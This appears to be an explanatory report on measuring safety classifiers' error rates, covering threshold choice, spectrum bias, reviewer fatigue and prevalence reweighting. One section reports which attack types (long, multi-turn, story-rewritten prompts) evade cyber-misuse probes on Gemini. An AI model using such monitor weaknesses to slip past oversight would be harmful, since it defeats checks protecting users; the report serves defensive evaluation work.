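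In 2005, two pairs of researchers debated in the journal *Machine Learning* whether the ROC curve changes with the class mix. The curve plots the share of harmful cases a classifier catches against its FPR, with one point for each threshold. Each axis is calculated from cases in a single class, so the curve should stay the same when the class mix changes. Supporters of the curve recommended it over accuracy largely for that reason.

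Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argued that one cannot expect the ROC curve to predict performance under a new class mix when the classes contain subclasses that matter to the outcome and whose frequencies change at different rates. They argued that the same is true when the class causally depends on some of the features.

Their example of causal dependence is a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and there are no other commitments. To add numbers, suppose each condition holds independently on half of all days, and a classifier that uses only the weather predicts golf on every pleasant day. The golfer plays on 25% of days. The weather is pleasant on a third of the days without golf, so the FPR is 33%. Now let the share of days with golf rise to 40%. If this is because the weather is pleasant on 80% of days,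 the FPR becomes 67%. If it is because the golfer is free on 80% of days, the FPR becomes 17%. The same rise in prevalence can therefore double or halve the FPR, depending on its cause.

Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accept this reasoning for golf but say that it applies mainly to problems where the features (X) produce the label (Y), written X → Y. Golf is such a problem because the weather and the diary decide whether there will be a game. In other problems, the label produces the features, written Y → X.

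Their first example of Y → X is infection. An organism causes fever, coughing and weakness. As it spreads, an infected person still has the same symptoms as before, unless the organism mutates. Their second example is a factory that coats fluorescent tubes with heated vapour. As the heating elements age, they fail more often and produce more defective tubes, but a defective tube gives the same test readings as before. In both examples, prevalence can rise without changing the FNR or the FPR. This is the label shift described earlier, while the example of golf on days of changing weather is closer to covariate shift.

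Fawcett and Flach acknowledge that their third example, mobile-phone fraud, counts partly against them. Fraudsters and legitimate customers are separate populations whose sizes change for unrelated reasons, which fits the Y → X picture. But the legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone only for emergencies, and there may be several kinds of fraudster as well. The two pairs of researchers agree that if one kind grows faster than the others, the behaviour of the whole class changes, which can change both error rates.

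How often the problem arises remains in dispute. Fawcett and Flach say that nobody can tell whether X → Y or Y → X problems are more common, and their examples are plausible but include no measured error rates. Even the infection example depends on who comes to be tested. If news of an epidemic brings in thousands of worried people with ordinary coughs, the FPR of a diagnosis based on symptoms could rise, although the organism has not changed.

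A safety classifier's type depends on the definition of "harmful". If it means that the writer wants to build a weapon, the intention shapes the words, so the label produces the features. If it means that the message asks for something a written policy forbids, the words decide the label. Under both definitions, growth in a subclass can change the error rates. For instance, if harmful traffic grows only because people send more veiled messages, the FNR rises, as in the earlier examples with a larger veiled share.

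The false alarms about the Middle East seem to be the same effect among benign conversations. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of benign conversations about nuclear weapons in the news and 0.01% of all other benign conversations. If the news conversations grow from 0.1% to 1% of benign traffic, the FPR rises from 0.012% to 0.03%, even though neither the classifier nor the harmful conversations have changed.

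Fawcett and Flach ask their critics what a developer should do instead of assuming constant rates. If the subclasses are known, the developer can measure each one's error rate separately. In the example, the 2% and 0.01% error rates stay the same through the news story, and only the subclasses' shares change.

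## Can a shortage of difficult benign cases hide false negatives?

A shortage of difficult benign cases can hide false negatives, even though the false negative rate at a fixed threshold depends only on harmful cases. Developers usually choose the threshold by looking at false positives, and if the test set contains only easy benign messages, a low threshold seems to cause few false alarms. When difficult benign messages arrive in deployment, the operator has to raise the threshold, and more harmful messages get through than expected from the test.

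A test set that lacks difficult benign cases often lacks difficult harmful ones too, which makes the measured FNR too low. It also tends to contain many harmful cases. Human reviewers overlook more harmful items when nearly everything they see is harmless, so they will miss a larger share of them in use than in such a test.

### How the threshold moves

Suppose a classifier scores messages on an open-ended scale. The scores of ordinary benign messages follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of harmful messages follow one centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The operator will accept a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. On a test set of ordinary benign messages, a threshold of 2.33 gives that rate, and 25% of harmful messages score below it.

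In deployment, however, 5% of benign messages are difficult ones, such as chemistry students' questions about toxic gases, and their scores centre on 2. At a threshold of 2.33 the classifier flags 37% of them, so the overall FPR is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 37% = 2.8%

Reviewers now get nearly three times as many false alarms as planned. To bring the FPR back to 1%, the operator must raise the threshold to about 2.95, where the classifier misses 48% of harmful messages. The developer's estimated miss rate of 25% was correct for a threshold of 2.33, but that threshold produces too many false alarms for the operator to use it.

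The damage depends on how common the difficult messages are:

| Difficult share of benign messages | Threshold for a 1% FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.33 | 25% |
| 1% | 2.46 | 30% |
| 5% | 2.95 | 48% |
| 10% | 3.31 | 62% |
| 20% | 3.65 | 74% |

The effect also depends on how closely the difficult benign messages resemble harmful ones. If their scores centred on 1 instead of 2, a 5% share would raise the FNR only to about 30%. An operator who accepts the extra false alarms can keep the old threshold, which leaves the FNR at 25%.

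This barely shows in the AUC, which is 0.983 with no difficult messages and 0.972 when they make up 5% of the benign messages. The change is small because 95% of the comparisons between a harmful and a benign message are as easy as before. At a strict threshold, however, most false positives come from the difficult 5%.

Many operators limit the number of false alarms instead of the rate, because reviewers can read only so many a day. Under such a limit, even growth in ordinary benign traffic raises the FNR. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared attack-detection systems on simulated security logs of a large technology company, allowing each system ten false positives a day. With ten times the people and traffic, the share of attacks one system found within this limit fell from 62% to 32%.

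Canale also gives an example with real files, in which he trained MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, to tell malware from benign Windows software. When the benign test files came from familiar build tools, MalConv caught 99.92% of the malware at an FPR of 0.1%. He then switched to benign test files from build tools he had kept out of the training data. MalConv scored 18% of these above 0.999. The AUC was still 0.958, but no threshold that held the FPR to 1% or less caught any malware.

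A model that used structural features of the files still caught 99.2% of the malware, so the new files were not hard in themselves. MalConv had apparently learned to recognise the build tools. Training on the unfamiliar files might have prevented this failure, so it was not only a test-set effect, but a test set without those files would not have revealed it. The effect on the FPR also depends on the share of benign files built with the unfamiliar tools. If that share had been only 1% for an operator, flagging 18% of those files would have added just 0.18 percentage points to the FPR.

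### Spectrum bias

Medical researchers use the term "spectrum bias" for errors that arise when a study covers only part of the range of patients who will get a test. The classic source is the case-control design, in which researchers recruit people known to have a disease and, separately, people known not to have it. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that the patients in such studies tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy". Severe disease is easier to detect, so the measured FNR is too low. Healthy controls have few conditions that mimic the disease, so the measured FPR is also too low.

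A developer who asks a language model for 500 harmful messages and 500 benign ones is running a case-control study. The model may well write explicit requests for a nerve agent as the harmful messages and requests for cake recipes as the benign ones. Anthropic's synthetic nuclear prompts were also too clear-cut.

In the bell-curve example, suppose that 30% of real harmful messages are veiled, that their scores centre on 1.5, and that the test set contains none of them. At the 2.33 threshold, the true FNR is 41% instead of 25%. If the operator also has to raise the threshold to 2.95 because of difficult benign messages, the FNR reaches 61%. Adding difficult benign cases to the test would reveal the need for a higher threshold, but the author would also have to write veiled harmful messages to reveal how many of them the classifier misses.

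#### What the "threefold" in the medical evidence measures

The best-known measurement of spectrum bias comes from Lijmer and colleagues, who reviewed 184 studies of diagnostic tests in 1999. Pavlou and colleagues report their result as a threefold overestimate of diagnostic performance in case-control studies, compared with studies that recruited patients and controls together. They don't say what was three times too high. It cannot have been sensitivity or specificity, neither of which can exceed 100%. Lijmer and colleagues compared diagnostic odds ratios, which combine both error rates:

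diagnostic odds ratio = [(1 − FNR) / FNR] × [(1 − FPR) / FPR]

For a classifier with an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 4%, this is 4 × 24 = 96. A study that overstated it threefold would report 288, but many pairs of error rates give that figure:

| Where the exaggeration lies | Reported FNR | Reported FPR |
|---|---|---|
| all in the FNR | 7.7% | 4% |
| equally in both | 12.6% | 2.3% |
| all in the FPR | 20% | 1.4% |

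So the threefold figure is good evidence that case-control studies overstate how well a test performs, but it doesn't show how much they understate the FNR, or whether they always do.

Ultrasound scans for deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg) give a more direct comparison. Pavlou and colleagues report that a study that enrolled every eligible patient in turn found a sensitivity of 70%, an FNR of 30%. Studies that did not enrol patients this way found a sensitivity of 100%. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that these studies may have left out complex cases, people who were hard to scan, or ambiguous results. The studies could also have differed in other ways, such as the skill of the person scanning.

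Leaving out ambiguous results can make a test look more accurate, even when the underlying evidence is the same. Some CT scans of the coronary arteries are unreadable in places, usually because of calcium deposits. Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that compared ways of handling these scans. When the researchers counted every unreadable result as an error, the AUC was 0.93. With more forgiving methods, which included dropping those results, it was between 0.96 and 0.99. Developers who remove ambiguous messages from a test set are doing the equivalent of dropping the unreadable results.

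The bias does not always appear. *Clinical accuracy of instrument-based SARS-CoV-2 antigen diagnostic tests*, a meta-analysis of Covid tests, recalculated its results without the case-control studies. Sensitivity was 76.6% and specificity 98.5%, much the same as when those studies were included.

#### Does sensitivity change with prevalence?

Textbooks usually present sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls them "inherently stable", though it adds that in practice they can vary with prevalence because of study design and population.

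Leeflang and colleagues looked for such variation in 23 meta-analyses. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* appears to summarise this review. In about a third of the meta-analyses, sensitivity or specificity was significantly associated with prevalence. In the pooled results, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose, so a clinic with a prevalence 20 points higher than another's might have an FPR 2 to 10 points higher.

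A likely reason for this trend is that prevalence is high in specialist clinics, where doctors have already sent the obviously healthy people home. The remaining patients without the disease are difficult benign cases, because they often have something that resembles it. The trend is therefore evidence that such cases raise the FPR, but we can infer little from it about the FNR unless someone raises the threshold in response.

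Accuracy can also vary between groups of patients within one study. The same article cites an exercise test for coronary artery disease. Among people with lower blood pressure, a positive result was 17 times as common in those with the disease as in those without it, but among people with higher blood pressure it was only 3.8 times as common. A study that recruited mostly people with lower blood pressure would make the test look much more accurate than it is for people with higher blood pressure.

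### Reviewers who rarely see a harmful case

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, but rarity does not change how most classifiers score a harmful message. Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target and varied how often the target was there. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

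Other researchers have since found the effect with simple shapes, letters, road hazards, luggage X-rays and mammograms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and American airport screeners, who look for very rare targets every day. In North America, for example, breast screening finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

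The cause is less clear. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses to wandering attention. An earlier result suggests that people also change how readily they report a target. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if people had simply become readier to report a target.

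The effect matters when reviewers check what a classifier has flagged. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier from the bell-curve example uses the 2.33 threshold. In a test that is half harmful and contains no difficult benign messages, 99% of flagged messages are harmful. In deployment, with a 5% share of difficult benign messages, only 2.6% of flagged messages are harmful. The classifier's own FNR is 25% in both settings. If reviewers then wrongly clear 7% of the flagged harmful messages in the test and 30% in deployment, the classifier and reviewers together miss 30% of harmful messages in the test and 47.5% in deployment. The 7% and 30% are miss rates from picture searches, and reading messages may be easier or harder, so the example shows only the direction of the error.

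Rarity can also distort the FNR when reviewers supply the true labels. A harmful message they overlook isn't counted as harmful. If they overlook the same share of the harmful messages the classifier caught as of those it missed, the measured FNR is still correct. More plausibly, the reviewers and the classifier both miss veiled messages, so the measured FNR is too low.

### Testing each kind of benign case separately

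*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that keeps different kinds of benign traffic separate. The Google DeepMind researchers wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used probes, small models that take as input a language model's internal activations while it processes a prompt. Probes need far less compute to run than a second language model.

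Cybersecurity has many difficult benign cases, because people who defend computers ask much the same questions as people who attack them. Kramár and colleagues tested four kinds of benign traffic:

- Short unrelated prompts, which in the final test were all about coding.
- Short "hard negatives", their term for difficult benign cases. These include questions about past break-ins and requests to check code for weaknesses. Security experts chose and labelled them.
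- Synthetic conversations about security that look as if they might turn malicious over several turns but never do.
- Long unrelated prompts, made by adding whole code repositories to ordinary coding requests. They average over 900,000 tokens.

They also had five kinds of attack prompt, including some hidden in equally long code. Lengthening harmful and benign prompts in similar ways is sensible, because otherwise a classifier could tell them apart by length alone.

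To choose each probe's threshold, they minimised a weighted average of the error rates:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight w is 50 for the FPR on unrelated traffic, 5 for the FNR on each kind of attack and 2 for the FPR on hard negatives. A rise of one percentage point in the FPR on unrelated traffic counts as much as 10 points in an FNR or 25 points in the FPR on hard negatives. Kramár and colleagues want to flag almost no unrelated prompts, but they accept occasionally flagging a security question. The weights reflect these priorities rather than how common each kind of prompt is.

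The researchers set the thresholds using only short unrelated prompts and short attacks, then tested on everything. The table gives the results for a prompted language model and three probes. The attention probe averages over the whole prompt, giving more weight to the tokens it identifies as important. The MultiMax probe instead uses the highest-scoring tokens. The "selected" probe, which the researchers chose for further experiments, averages over short stretches of text and uses the highest average.

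| Test set | Weight | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Attention probe | MultiMax probe (20 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FPR** | | | | | |
| Short unrelated prompts | 50 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Short hard negatives | 2 | 14.1% | 6.7% | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 2 | 19.7% | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| Long unrelated prompts | 50 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| **FNR** | | | | | |
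| Short attacks | 5 | 8.6% | 8.6% | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 5 | 13.5% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 20.9% |
| Long attacks | 5 | 6.1% | 3.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Known jailbreaks | 5 | 8.7% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.6% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 5 | 20.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% | 38.5% |

The MultiMax probe caught every long attack and had an FPR of only 1.1% on short unrelated prompts, but it also flagged 82% of long benign prompts, whether or not they had anything to do with security. This is probably because some token among 900,000 is almost bound to score highly. A test without long benign prompts would have missed these false positives and made the probe look like an excellent detector of long attacks.

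An alternative weighting in the same paper shows what happens when one tries to reduce the false alarms. With a weight of 1 for false negatives instead of 5, which favours higher thresholds, the MultiMax probe's FPR on long prompts fell to 23%. That is still far too high for general use, yet the FNR on short attacks had already risen to 18%, and the FNR on known jailbreaks from 7.6% to 57.4%. (The researchers pick the best of 100 training runs for each weighting, so the two sets of figures may come from different runs of the same design.)

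The attention probe has the opposite fault. It flagged none of the long unrelated prompts but missed 88% of the long attacks, because a short harmful request hardly affects an average over so much text. Its overall weighted error is still only 3.5%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so an operator who saw only the overall figures would not know that the probe misses most long attacks. The overall figures are also hard to reproduce. Applying the stated weights to the nine published rates gives about 3.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, not 2.0%, so the paper's total is probably based on a finer breakdown of the data.

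The results for hard negatives are less certain than the others. Kramár and colleagues do not give the number of hard negatives, but the percentages fit 149 short prompts and 61 conversations. If that is right, the selected probe's FPR is between about 4% and 12% on short hard negatives and between about 6% and 22% on conversations. The test also has no long hard negatives, such as a request to find security holes in a large code repository. The rates for short security questions and long coding requests do not show how often the probe would flag such requests.

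### Labelling look-alikes by cause

A developer who finds many false positives also needs to know what caused them. Canale's simulator generates the activity of 200 employees and their company's computers, about 415,000 logged events a day, and inserts 26 types of attack. It also inserts legitimate work that resembles an attack, which he calls "look-alikes", and labels each one with its cause. The causes include an engineer's use of emergency access during an outage, a nightly backup that copies a great deal of data, the launch of a new service, tools that measure a program's performance, and newly installed software.

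With these labels, Canale can separate look-alikes from other false positives. One detection system produced 32.7 false positives a day, of which 16.0 were look-alikes. Canale then had Gemini 4 read each alert and close those it judged harmless. This left 3.3 false positives a day, of which 2.7 were look-alikes. Gemini 4 also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the system had found, so counting only false positives would make the change look better than it was.

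Knowing the cause can also suggest a fix. One type of attack copies unusual amounts of data between sites, much as a backup does. Detectors that ignored the time of day raised alarms about the backups and missed 12 of the 14 attacks of this type. Canale then compared each flow of data with what was normal for that hour. Together with a similar check on database reads, this caught 29 of 39 previously missed attacks and added no false positives. He wrote the checks after seeing these misses, so they may work less well on attacks he has not seen. But if the simulator had not included backups, he might never have noticed that the detectors needed to account for the hour.

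The simulator also provides an exception to the rule that benign cases do not affect the FNR directly. Some detection systems give less weight to a warning sign the more often it appears. One such system treated a program's first appearance on the network as suspicious, and found 70% of attacks that used new malicious programs. When Canale added 300 new benign programs a day, first appearances became common and the system gave them less weight. It then found only 5% of the same kind of attack, so its FNR rose from 30% to 95% without any change in the attacks or any decision by an operator. A test with too few new benign programs would not have revealed this increase.

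These results come from a simulated company, and Canale describes them as best cases because every log is complete. The simulation also includes only the look-alikes he thought of. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where only one kind of log was available, his systems detected the intruders within the false-alarm limit only once.

### Can a test set have too many difficult cases?

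A test set full of difficult benign cases is no more representative than one without any if the developer pools all the benign cases and sets the threshold on the total. In the bell-curve example, suppose half of the benign test messages are difficult, but only 5% are in deployment. To get an FPR of 1% on the test, the developer must set the threshold at about 4.05, and the classifier then misses 85% of harmful messages. Its FPR in deployment would be only about 0.1%. With a threshold of 2.95, it would catch more than three times as many harmful messages and still stay within the 1% limit in deployment.

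Pooling the benign cases causes the error, and the developer can avoid it by measuring each kind separately. At a threshold of 2.95, the classifier flags 0.16% of ordinary benign messages and 17% of difficult ones. Weighting these rates by the real shares of 95% and 5% gives the correct overall FPR of 1%, whatever the mix in the test set.

Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, tested the same principle on real patients. They had complete results for 1,295 people with suspected deep vein thrombosis, of whom 289 had it. They repeatedly kept all 289 and drew a random sample of the others, then counted each sampled person more than once to make up for those left out. In the full group, 30% of people with an abnormal result on the D-dimer blood test had the disease. The samples gave the same figure, even when half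 of the people in them had the disease. An artificial mix does not distort the estimate if the cases in each class are a representative sample and the researchers know what fraction of the class they took.

All of the people without the disease in that study had a painful and swollen or red leg, so they were difficult benign cases. The blood test wrongly flagged 62% of them. If Biesheuvel and colleagues had used healthy volunteers as controls, the FPR would almost certainly have been much lower. Weighting could not have corrected it, because the study would have had no disease-free people with these symptoms to weight more heavily.

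Including more difficult cases than deployment would supply also reduces the number of messages needed to measure the FPR on them. Measuring an FPR of 17% to within 3 percentage points takes about 600 difficult messages, and a random sample of benign traffic would need about 12,000 messages to include that many. Developers should choose the difficult cases by subject or cause, not by whether the classifier flagged them. A set made up entirely of the classifier's own false positives would give an FPR of 100%, however often the classifier makes such mistakes.

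The developer still has to find out how common the difficult cases are. In the example, if the developer knows only that these cases make up between 1% and 10% of benign traffic, the FNR at a 1% FPR could be anywhere from 30% to 62%. Writing more test messages would not narrow that range.

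## How can a test result be reweighted to the deployment mix?

The simplest correction keeps the FNR and FPR from the test and puts the deployment prevalence into the formulas for the FOR and precision. For a classifier with an FNR of 5.2% and an FPR of 0.1%, the results are:

| Deployment prevalence | FOR | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0005% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00005% | 0.9% |

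For rare harms, few developers know the prevalence even to within a factor of ten, so they have to estimate it.

### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

An operator can always count what share of traffic the classifier flags. Call this flag rate q, and write TPR (true positive rate) for 1 − FNR. Some flags are correct and the rest are false alarms:

q = π TPR + (1 − π) FPR

Solving for the prevalence gives

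π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The classifier in the first confusion matrix flagged 78 of 1,000 messages, or 7.8%, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 4%. The formula gives (7.8 − 4) / (80 − 4), or 5%, the true prevalence. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the estimator stays unbiased when prevalence differs between the test and deployment, as long as TPR and FPR do not. Methods that use the test set's precision and FOR instead are biased when prevalence differs. On a test with 50 harmful and 50 benign messages, the same classifier has a precision of 95.2% and an FOR of 17.2%. Applying those figures to the 78 flagged and 922 unflagged messages gives an estimate of 233 harmful messages, when there are 50.

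If harm is common, the correction is fairly stable. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents, and its detector flagged 26.1% of them. On 200 skills with known labels, the detector had a TPR of 82.5% and an FPR of 5.8%, so the corrected prevalence is 26.5%. The FPR is based on 8 errors on 137 safe skills, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 3% to 11%. Across that range, the corrected prevalence only varies from about 29% down to 21%.

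#### Why rare harms defeat it

Now suppose a classifier with a TPR of 94.8% flags 0.4% of conversations, or 4,000 in a million. The estimated prevalence depends almost entirely on the FPR:

| FPR | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42% |
| 0.1% | 0.32% |
| 0.2% | 0.21% |
| 0.3% | 0.11% |
| 0.4% | 0 |

At a higher FPR the estimate is negative. A test like Anthropic's, with no false positives in about 80 benign prompts, has an upper bound of 3.7% for the FPR, so it is compatible with every row and can't rule out a prevalence of zero. If the TPR is right, the prevalence is at most 0.42%, because false alarms can only reduce the share of flags that are correct.

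Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this after using GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of points from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The model's FPR was 3.2%, so any flag rate below 3.2% becomes a prevalence of zero. But that FPR is based on only 3 errors in 94 pairs, and the true rate could be from about 1% to 9%. A zero produced this way shows only that all the flags could be false alarms, and similar pairs may still exist.

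The variance formula shows what kind of extra data would help. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) divides the variance into parts for the sensitivity study, the specificity study and the main survey. In this report's terms, with n messages in traffic and m₁ harmful and m₀ benign test cases, it is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + π² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − π)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

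Take a million messages, 220 harmful test cases, 3,000 benign ones and an FPR of 0.1%. The estimated prevalence is 0.32%, give or take 0.12 percentage points, and about 98% of the variance comes from the benign test cases. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a labelling budget between the two classes, and for these figures it recommends about 35 benign cases for every harmful one. (This division suits an estimate of prevalence, not of the FNR.)

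Another remedy is to apply the correction only to a part of the population where harm is common. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) estimated how many of about five million Texas police reports on road crashes mentioned a pregnant person. A keyword search picked out 6,840 reports, and a model confirmed 5,333 (78%) of them. Across all five million reports, an FPR of just 0.1% would produce about 5,000 false positives, almost as many as the confirmed cases. Among the 6,840, the same FPR would produce only one or two. Rafe and Das therefore corrected for the model's errors within that group and separately estimated how many cases the keyword search had missed.

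#### What the flag rate cannot reveal

The correction can't be used to check whether the FNR itself is wrong. Suppose all 4,000 flags in the million conversations are correct. The flag rate is 0.4% whether the classifier misses 5.2% of harmful conversations, which is about 220, or half of them, which is 4,000.

The formula cannot estimate prevalence if the classifier flags harmful and benign items at the same rate. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, the flag rate is then the same at every prevalence. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an extreme case, an automatic quality check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so it could not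 detect most kinds of bad answer. Its TPR and FPR were both zero, so the estimator becomes zero divided by zero.

### Label-shift methods

The same idea works with more than two classes. Suppose a classifier sorts messages into weapons, self-harm and benign. The share of messages it labels "weapons" is the sum, over the three true classes, of each class's real share times the rate at which the classifier labels that class "weapons". Each label gives one such equation, and solving the three together gives the real shares.

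Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this black-box shift estimation, because it uses only the classifier's outputs. Their example is a pneumonia detector that flags 0.1% of patients for months and then 5% in January. They prove that, with enough data, the method finds the right shares under three conditions:

- Cases within each class look the same in the test and in deployment (the label shift defined earlier).
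- Every class in deployment also appears in the test data.
- The confusion matrix is invertible, which roughly means that the classifier responds differently to each class. If it treats weapons and self-harm messages identically, no calculation can separate their shares.

Counting flags ignores how confident the classifier was. A score of 0.51 and a score of 0.99 both count as one flag. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the scores themselves, treating each as a probability that holds at the class mix of the labelled data:

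1. Take the prevalence in the labelled data as the first guess.
2. Adjust each new message's score to the guessed prevalence, using Bayes' rule.
3. Average the adjusted scores to get a new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

For two classes, step 2 multiplies the odds of harm by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old ones. If half the dataset is harmful, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the odds fall to about 0.0009, or a 0.09% chance that the message is harmful.

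Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial data with equal classes and tried both methods on new data with other class mixes. When the true share of one class was 10%, their method estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. At 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. All four estimates were too close to the 50% share in the training data. A likely reason is that they measured the network's error rates on its own training data, where a network usually makes fewer errors, so the correction was too small. A developer who takes error rates from synthetic cases that are too easy would also correct too little.

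In experiments by Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, the score-based method's mean squared error was between a half and a tenth of the confusion-matrix method's. But this requires calibrated scores, meaning, for example, that 70% of messages with a score of 0.7 are harmful. Neural networks' scores are often not calibrated without adjustment, and earlier work had found the score-based method worse than the confusion-matrix method with unadjusted networks.

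#### When the error rates don't transfer

Both label-shift methods assume that the classifier's error rates are the same on the new data. This assumption is doubtful when a developer measures those rates on synthetic messages and applies them to real ones.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong when language models grade other models' answers. On biology questions, one grader's TPR exceeded its FPR by 0.38 for answers from one model, but by only 0.09 for answers from another. Applying the grader's error rates on one model's answers to both models led to a confident conclusion that the wrong model was better. The errors are large because the formula divides by TPR − FPR. When that difference is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the FPR moves the estimated prevalence by roughly ten points. In some of Fiedler's simulations,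 the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

### Weighting by stratum

Error rates transfer more reliably if the developer measures each kind of case separately and weights the results, as in the bell-curve example:

FPR = sum over strata of (share of benign traffic) × (FPR in the stratum)

Suppose a test has 20 ordinary benign cases with no errors and 60 difficult ones with 12 errors, and benign traffic is 98% ordinary.

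| | Test cases | Errors | FPR | Share of benign traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 0 | 0% | 98% |
| Difficult | 60 | 12 | 20% | 2% |
| Pooled | 80 | 12 | 15% | |
| Weighted | | | 0.4% | |

The weighted figure of 0.4% uses the right mix, unlike the pooled 15%, but 98% of its weight rests on 20 cases.

Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, as multiple variants of one seed prompt do. If case i has weight wᵢ, then

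effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Each case's weight is its stratum's share of traffic divided by its share of the test. An ordinary case has a weight of 0.98 / 0.25 = 3.92, and a difficult one 0.02 / 0.75 = 0.027. The weights add up to 80 and their squares to about 307, so the effective sample size is 80² / 307, or about 21. The 80 cases are roughly as informative about overall FPR as 21 randomly chosen benign messages.

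Finding no errors in 20 ordinary cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 14% in that stratum, so the overall FPR could also be about 14%. The usual formula for the standard error of a stratified estimate gives a 95% interval of only about 0.2% to 0.6%, because it treats the variance in the ordinary stratum as zero when no errors occurred there. A developer should use the upper bound for zero errors in any stratum without observed errors.

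A better design would put a larger share of the test cases in the ordinary stratum. A standard rule from survey sampling sets each stratum's sample size in proportion to the stratum's share of the population times its standard deviation. If the true FPRs were 0.1% for ordinary cases and 20% for difficult ones, about four-fifths of the test cases should be ordinary. Difficult cases would still be about ten times as common in the test as in benign traffic, because each one gives more information about the total number of errors.

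A stratum can also hide differences among its cases. *From Alarms to Probabilities* describes a study in which people reviewed recordings of industrial machines to check automatic alarms. The reviewers had an FPR of 57.9% on a set of especially hard recordings. Those recordings came from a pool that also contained easier ones, so the researchers assumed an FPR between 15% and 30% for the whole pool. For pools with clearer sounds, they assumed an FPR between 5% and 10%. They then estimated the prevalence in each pool across the full range of FPRs they had assumed for it.

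Using a range of FPRs is sensible, though it can leave a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers with a TPR of 90% called 40% of the hard pool positive, its prevalence would be 33% at the lower FPR and 17% at the higher one, a twofold difference that a single average FPR would have hidden.

### Importance weights

Many differences between synthetic and real messages don't divide neatly into strata. Length, formality and subject may all vary at once. Importance weighting gives each test case its own weight:

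w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here p(x) is how often an item like x occurs in deployment, and q(x), which is different from the flag rate q, is how often it occurs in the test set. A kind of message three times as common in deployment as in the test set gets a weight of 3. The weighted FPR is the total weight of the wrongly flagged benign cases divided by the total weight of all benign cases. Stratum weights are the special case in which every item in a stratum has the same weight.

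Nobody can write down p(x) for chat messages, but the ratio is easier to estimate than either part. A second classifier that tells real messages from synthetic ones, like those described earlier, can supply it. If this classifier learns from an equal mixture of the two and gives a message a probability s of being real, then

w = s / (1 − s)

This follows because, among messages like x in the mixture, the real share is p(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]. A synthetic message with s = 0.5 gets a weight of 1, and one with s = 0.9 gets a weight of 9. This works only if s is a calibrated probability. For the FPR, the synthetic messages in the mixture should all be benign, and the real ones can come from ordinary traffic.

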